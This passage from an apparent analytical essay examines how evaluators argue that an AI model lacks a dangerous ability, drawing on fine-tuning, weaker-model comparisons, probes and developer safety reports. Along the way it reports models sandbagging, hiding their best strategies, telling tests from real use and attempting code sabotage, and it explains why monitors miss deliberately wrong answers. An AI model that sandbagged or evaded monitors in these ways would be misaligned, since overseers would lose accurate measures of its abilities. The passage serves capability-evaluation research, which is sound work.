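| Substitute | Another system, at least as capable, cannot do it | The comparison holds for this task, and the other system's limit is genuine |
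| Extrapolation | The trend from weaker models stays below the danger level | The trend continues, and earlier scores were close to those models' best |
| Missing prerequisite | The task needs a skill that the system lacks | The skill is absent, necessary and not available from elsewhere |

Mahran's proof doesn't cover **fine-tuning**, because fine-tuning changes the system, and a changed system may no longer imitate the weaker one. Fine-tuning supports an upper bound on the system's ability only if the system would also hold back on the training tasks, the training penalises it for doing so, and the penalty removes the behaviour. Suppose testers divide ten dangerous tasks at random into five for training and five for testing. If the system holds back on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set and that training never penalises the system for holding back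 on it.

Training may also fail to penalize a system for hiding an ability. A system that is better than the people who wrote its training examples can copy them perfectly and still hide its best work. Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples, but it rewards only what the system tries, so a system can hide its best strategy by never trying it. Other abilities, such as learning on the job over a month, may be impractical to train for directly. Success on password-locked models doesn't show that training will reveal abilities a model hides for its own goals. Taylor and colleagues warn that such a model may be harder to unlock.

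**A substitute at least as capable.** This route depends on two inequalities:

capability of the system ≤ capability of the substitute ≤ the limit.

Testers have to defend both claims. A model that is stronger overall may still be weaker at the task in question, and saying that the substitute's ability is limited is itself a claim of inability. This approach is most useful when people have studied the substitute for longer, or have used it widely without the feared harm.

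Testers can estimate a model's abilities by extrapolating from the scores of weaker models, which are easier to trust because weaker models are presumably worse at concealment. But if testers elicited the abilities of all the weaker models poorly, the trend will be too low throughout. Abilities can also jump from one model to the next. AISI tested which mathematics problems models could solve without written reasoning, and measured the problems' difficulty by how long they take people. According to OpenAI, the result was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. A forecast that allowed for only a doubling would have been far too low, though AISI cautions that leaked problems may have inflated the estimate.

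A system can't do a task if it lacks a prerequisite, such as a required skill. In its strictest form, which follows from Mahran's theory, the argument is that a system that can't distinguish two cases with no correct answer in common must get one of them wrong. But the system could fake its failure to distinguish them. The absence of the prerequisite therefore needs proof too, and the argument helps only if that proof is easier than proving directly that the ability is absent. It can be easier when the prerequisite is outside the system's control, such as a laboratory or a network connection.

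An ability may also come from the system around the model. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, tested a small model with 1.2 billion parameters on a program containing nine planted weaknesses. The model found all nine when it ran in a pipeline with hand-written pattern detection and a collection of ready-made exploits. Without those parts, it confirmed none of the weaknesses by crashing the program and pointed to the correct line of code for two. A tester who examined only the model would have underestimated what someone could do with it.

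OpenAI argues that monitors should notice any misbehaviour by Astra that requires complex reasoning, because it found no evidence that Astra can hide such reasoning inside unrelated text. In one test, it asked models to secretly solve difficult mathematics problems while doing programming work. Astra solved some, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always noticed. This is good evidence about the tested setup, but Astra might hide its reasoning better if prompted differently. The argument also covers fewer tasks as models learn to do more without written reasoning.

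### What access to internals adds

Testers who can read a model's internal activity can look for things its behaviour doesn't reveal. They might train a probe, a small program that reads this activity, to detect whether the model recognises a test. If the probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model's internal activity must differ between them. But Mahran shows that the activity can also differ when the readings are the same, unless the probe preserves all the information it reads. For example, a probe that averages two numbers gives 2 for both (1, 3) and (2, 2). So probes, like tests of behaviour, are much better at showing that something is present than that it is absent.

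In principle, examining a system's internals could still help set an upper bound on its abilities. A system that could not distinguish tests from real use could not hold back only when tested. But showing that a system cannot make this distinction would require a probe that misses none of the relevant information in its internals. For Claude Sonnet 5, the evidence suggests that it can tell the two apart.

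Evaluators can also use internal readings to check what the model writes. Mahran considers an evaluator who compares several sources, such as the answer, the written reasoning, an internal probe and a system log. If the model controls one source without affecting the others, it can mislead a careful evaluator only about differences that the other sources don't show. A log the model can't alter is therefore better evidence than an explanation it writes.

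OpenAI's results fit this. A specialised monitor that saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning almost always caught its attempts to sabotage OpenAI's code, because the sabotage itself was visible. But when Astra sandbagged on the multiple-choice questions, the first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring caught almost none of it, even with the full record, because a deliberately wrong choice leaves the same record of actions as an honest mistake.

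### How safety reports argue that a model lacks an ability

Some developers avoid the problem by treating an ability as present until they can rule it out. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It strengthened its safeguards without waiting for proof, and later concluded that Astra had reached that level.

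In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic relied partly on comparisons with earlier models. It judged that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and about as capable at AI research as Claude Mythos 5. It concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and was not close to replacing the company's research staff. The comparisons are evidence against a sudden leap in ability, but they set an upper bound on Opus 5's abilities only if the earlier models' limits are well established.

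OpenAI also uses worst-case bounds for some biology tests by counting every refusal as a success. On a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, this raised Astra's score from 41.4% to 45.4%, still below the threshold of 54%. Refusals therefore can't explain why the model fell short on that test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, left out refused questions, but neither method corrects for hidden underperformance.

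OpenAI makes a more ambitious argument that Astra is below the Critical level in biology. At that level, a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, or carry out the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI expects designing new biological agents to be one of the bottlenecks, and tests related skills with four prediction tasks. For three of the tasks, it also reports results from a helpful-only version of Astra.

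| Prediction task | Astra | Helpful-only version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of viral vectors | 0.528 | – | 0.600 |
| Effects of mutations on a protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Cell entry by bat coronaviruses | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

This argument combines a missing prerequisite with a substitute. Its strengths are that three of the tests use unpublished data, which makes leaked answers unlikely, and that the helpful-only version should remove most ordinary refusals. Some scores are also well below their thresholds. Better elicitation would have to raise the coronavirus score by 0.30 to reach its threshold, but the viral vectors score by only 0.072.

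The link between the tests and the danger is less certain. OpenAI describes the bottlenecks as a hypothesis, the tasks as proxies, and its thresholds as preliminary. Three of the thresholds draw on a survey of 14 outside experts. The helpful-only version is also an imperfect substitute, since it did worse than the ordinary model on the protein task. To guard against this, OpenAI uses the better of the two scores.

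In one test that OpenAI is retiring, models had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Both versions of Astra scored 0.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, while picking one candidate at random would succeed about 20% of the time. Astra's score therefore can't be a straightforward measure of how much it knows about proteins. The most likely reason for the zero may be innocent, because OpenAI had not told the models that exactly one candidate was correct.

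The largest gap is the assumption that Astra was trying to do well. OpenAI lists prompting and scaffolding among its elicitation methods, describes its results as a lower bound, and says that further fine-tuning could bring out more. It also found that Astra can sandbag undetected when told to. OpenAI's conclusion therefore depends on evidence that the model is well aligned, which comes largely from other tests of behaviour. Assessments of alignment can change. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low", a change that its August 2026 Risk Report attributes to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

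OpenAI's argument supports the claim that Astra falls short on these tasks under the elicitation methods tried, but it does not establish an upper bound on the model's ability at biological design. OpenAI could strengthen the argument by fine-tuning a copy of Astra on solved examples of each task and testing the copy on new ones. It could also run the same procedure on a model known to have a hidden ability of this kind, to check that the training reveals it.
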